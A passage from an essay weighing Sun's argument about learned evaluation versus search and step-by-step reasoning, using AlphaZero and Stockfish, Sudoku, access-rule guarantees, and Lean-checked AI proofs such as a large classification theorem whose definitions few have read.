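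AlphaZero fits this account, since a richer evaluation let it win with a thousandth of Stockfish's search. But Stockfish later returned to the top with a small network and extensive search, so the trade-off also depends on how much computing time evaluation and search each take. Sudoku is harder for Sun to explain. The grid and the rules contain all the information needed, but a player still has to reason through many steps to reach the solution. The same is true of the dinner guests and of Amazon's access rules. Sun could reply that a model might learn to produce such conclusions directly, but that would not be enough for access rules, because the customer needs a guarantee.

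Formal proof partly supports his argument. When OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof, Lean let people trust a result they could hardly read. But during the search for a proof, the checker also helps the model by rejecting its bad steps.

An interface for people must also be readable. Nobody will read 43 million lines of proof, and nobody has to, because a kernel checks them. But people do need to read the statement of the classification theorem, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. As of November 2026, the Xena post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of those groups carefully. According to the post, the best evidence that they are right is that the agents managed to prove the theorem from them.
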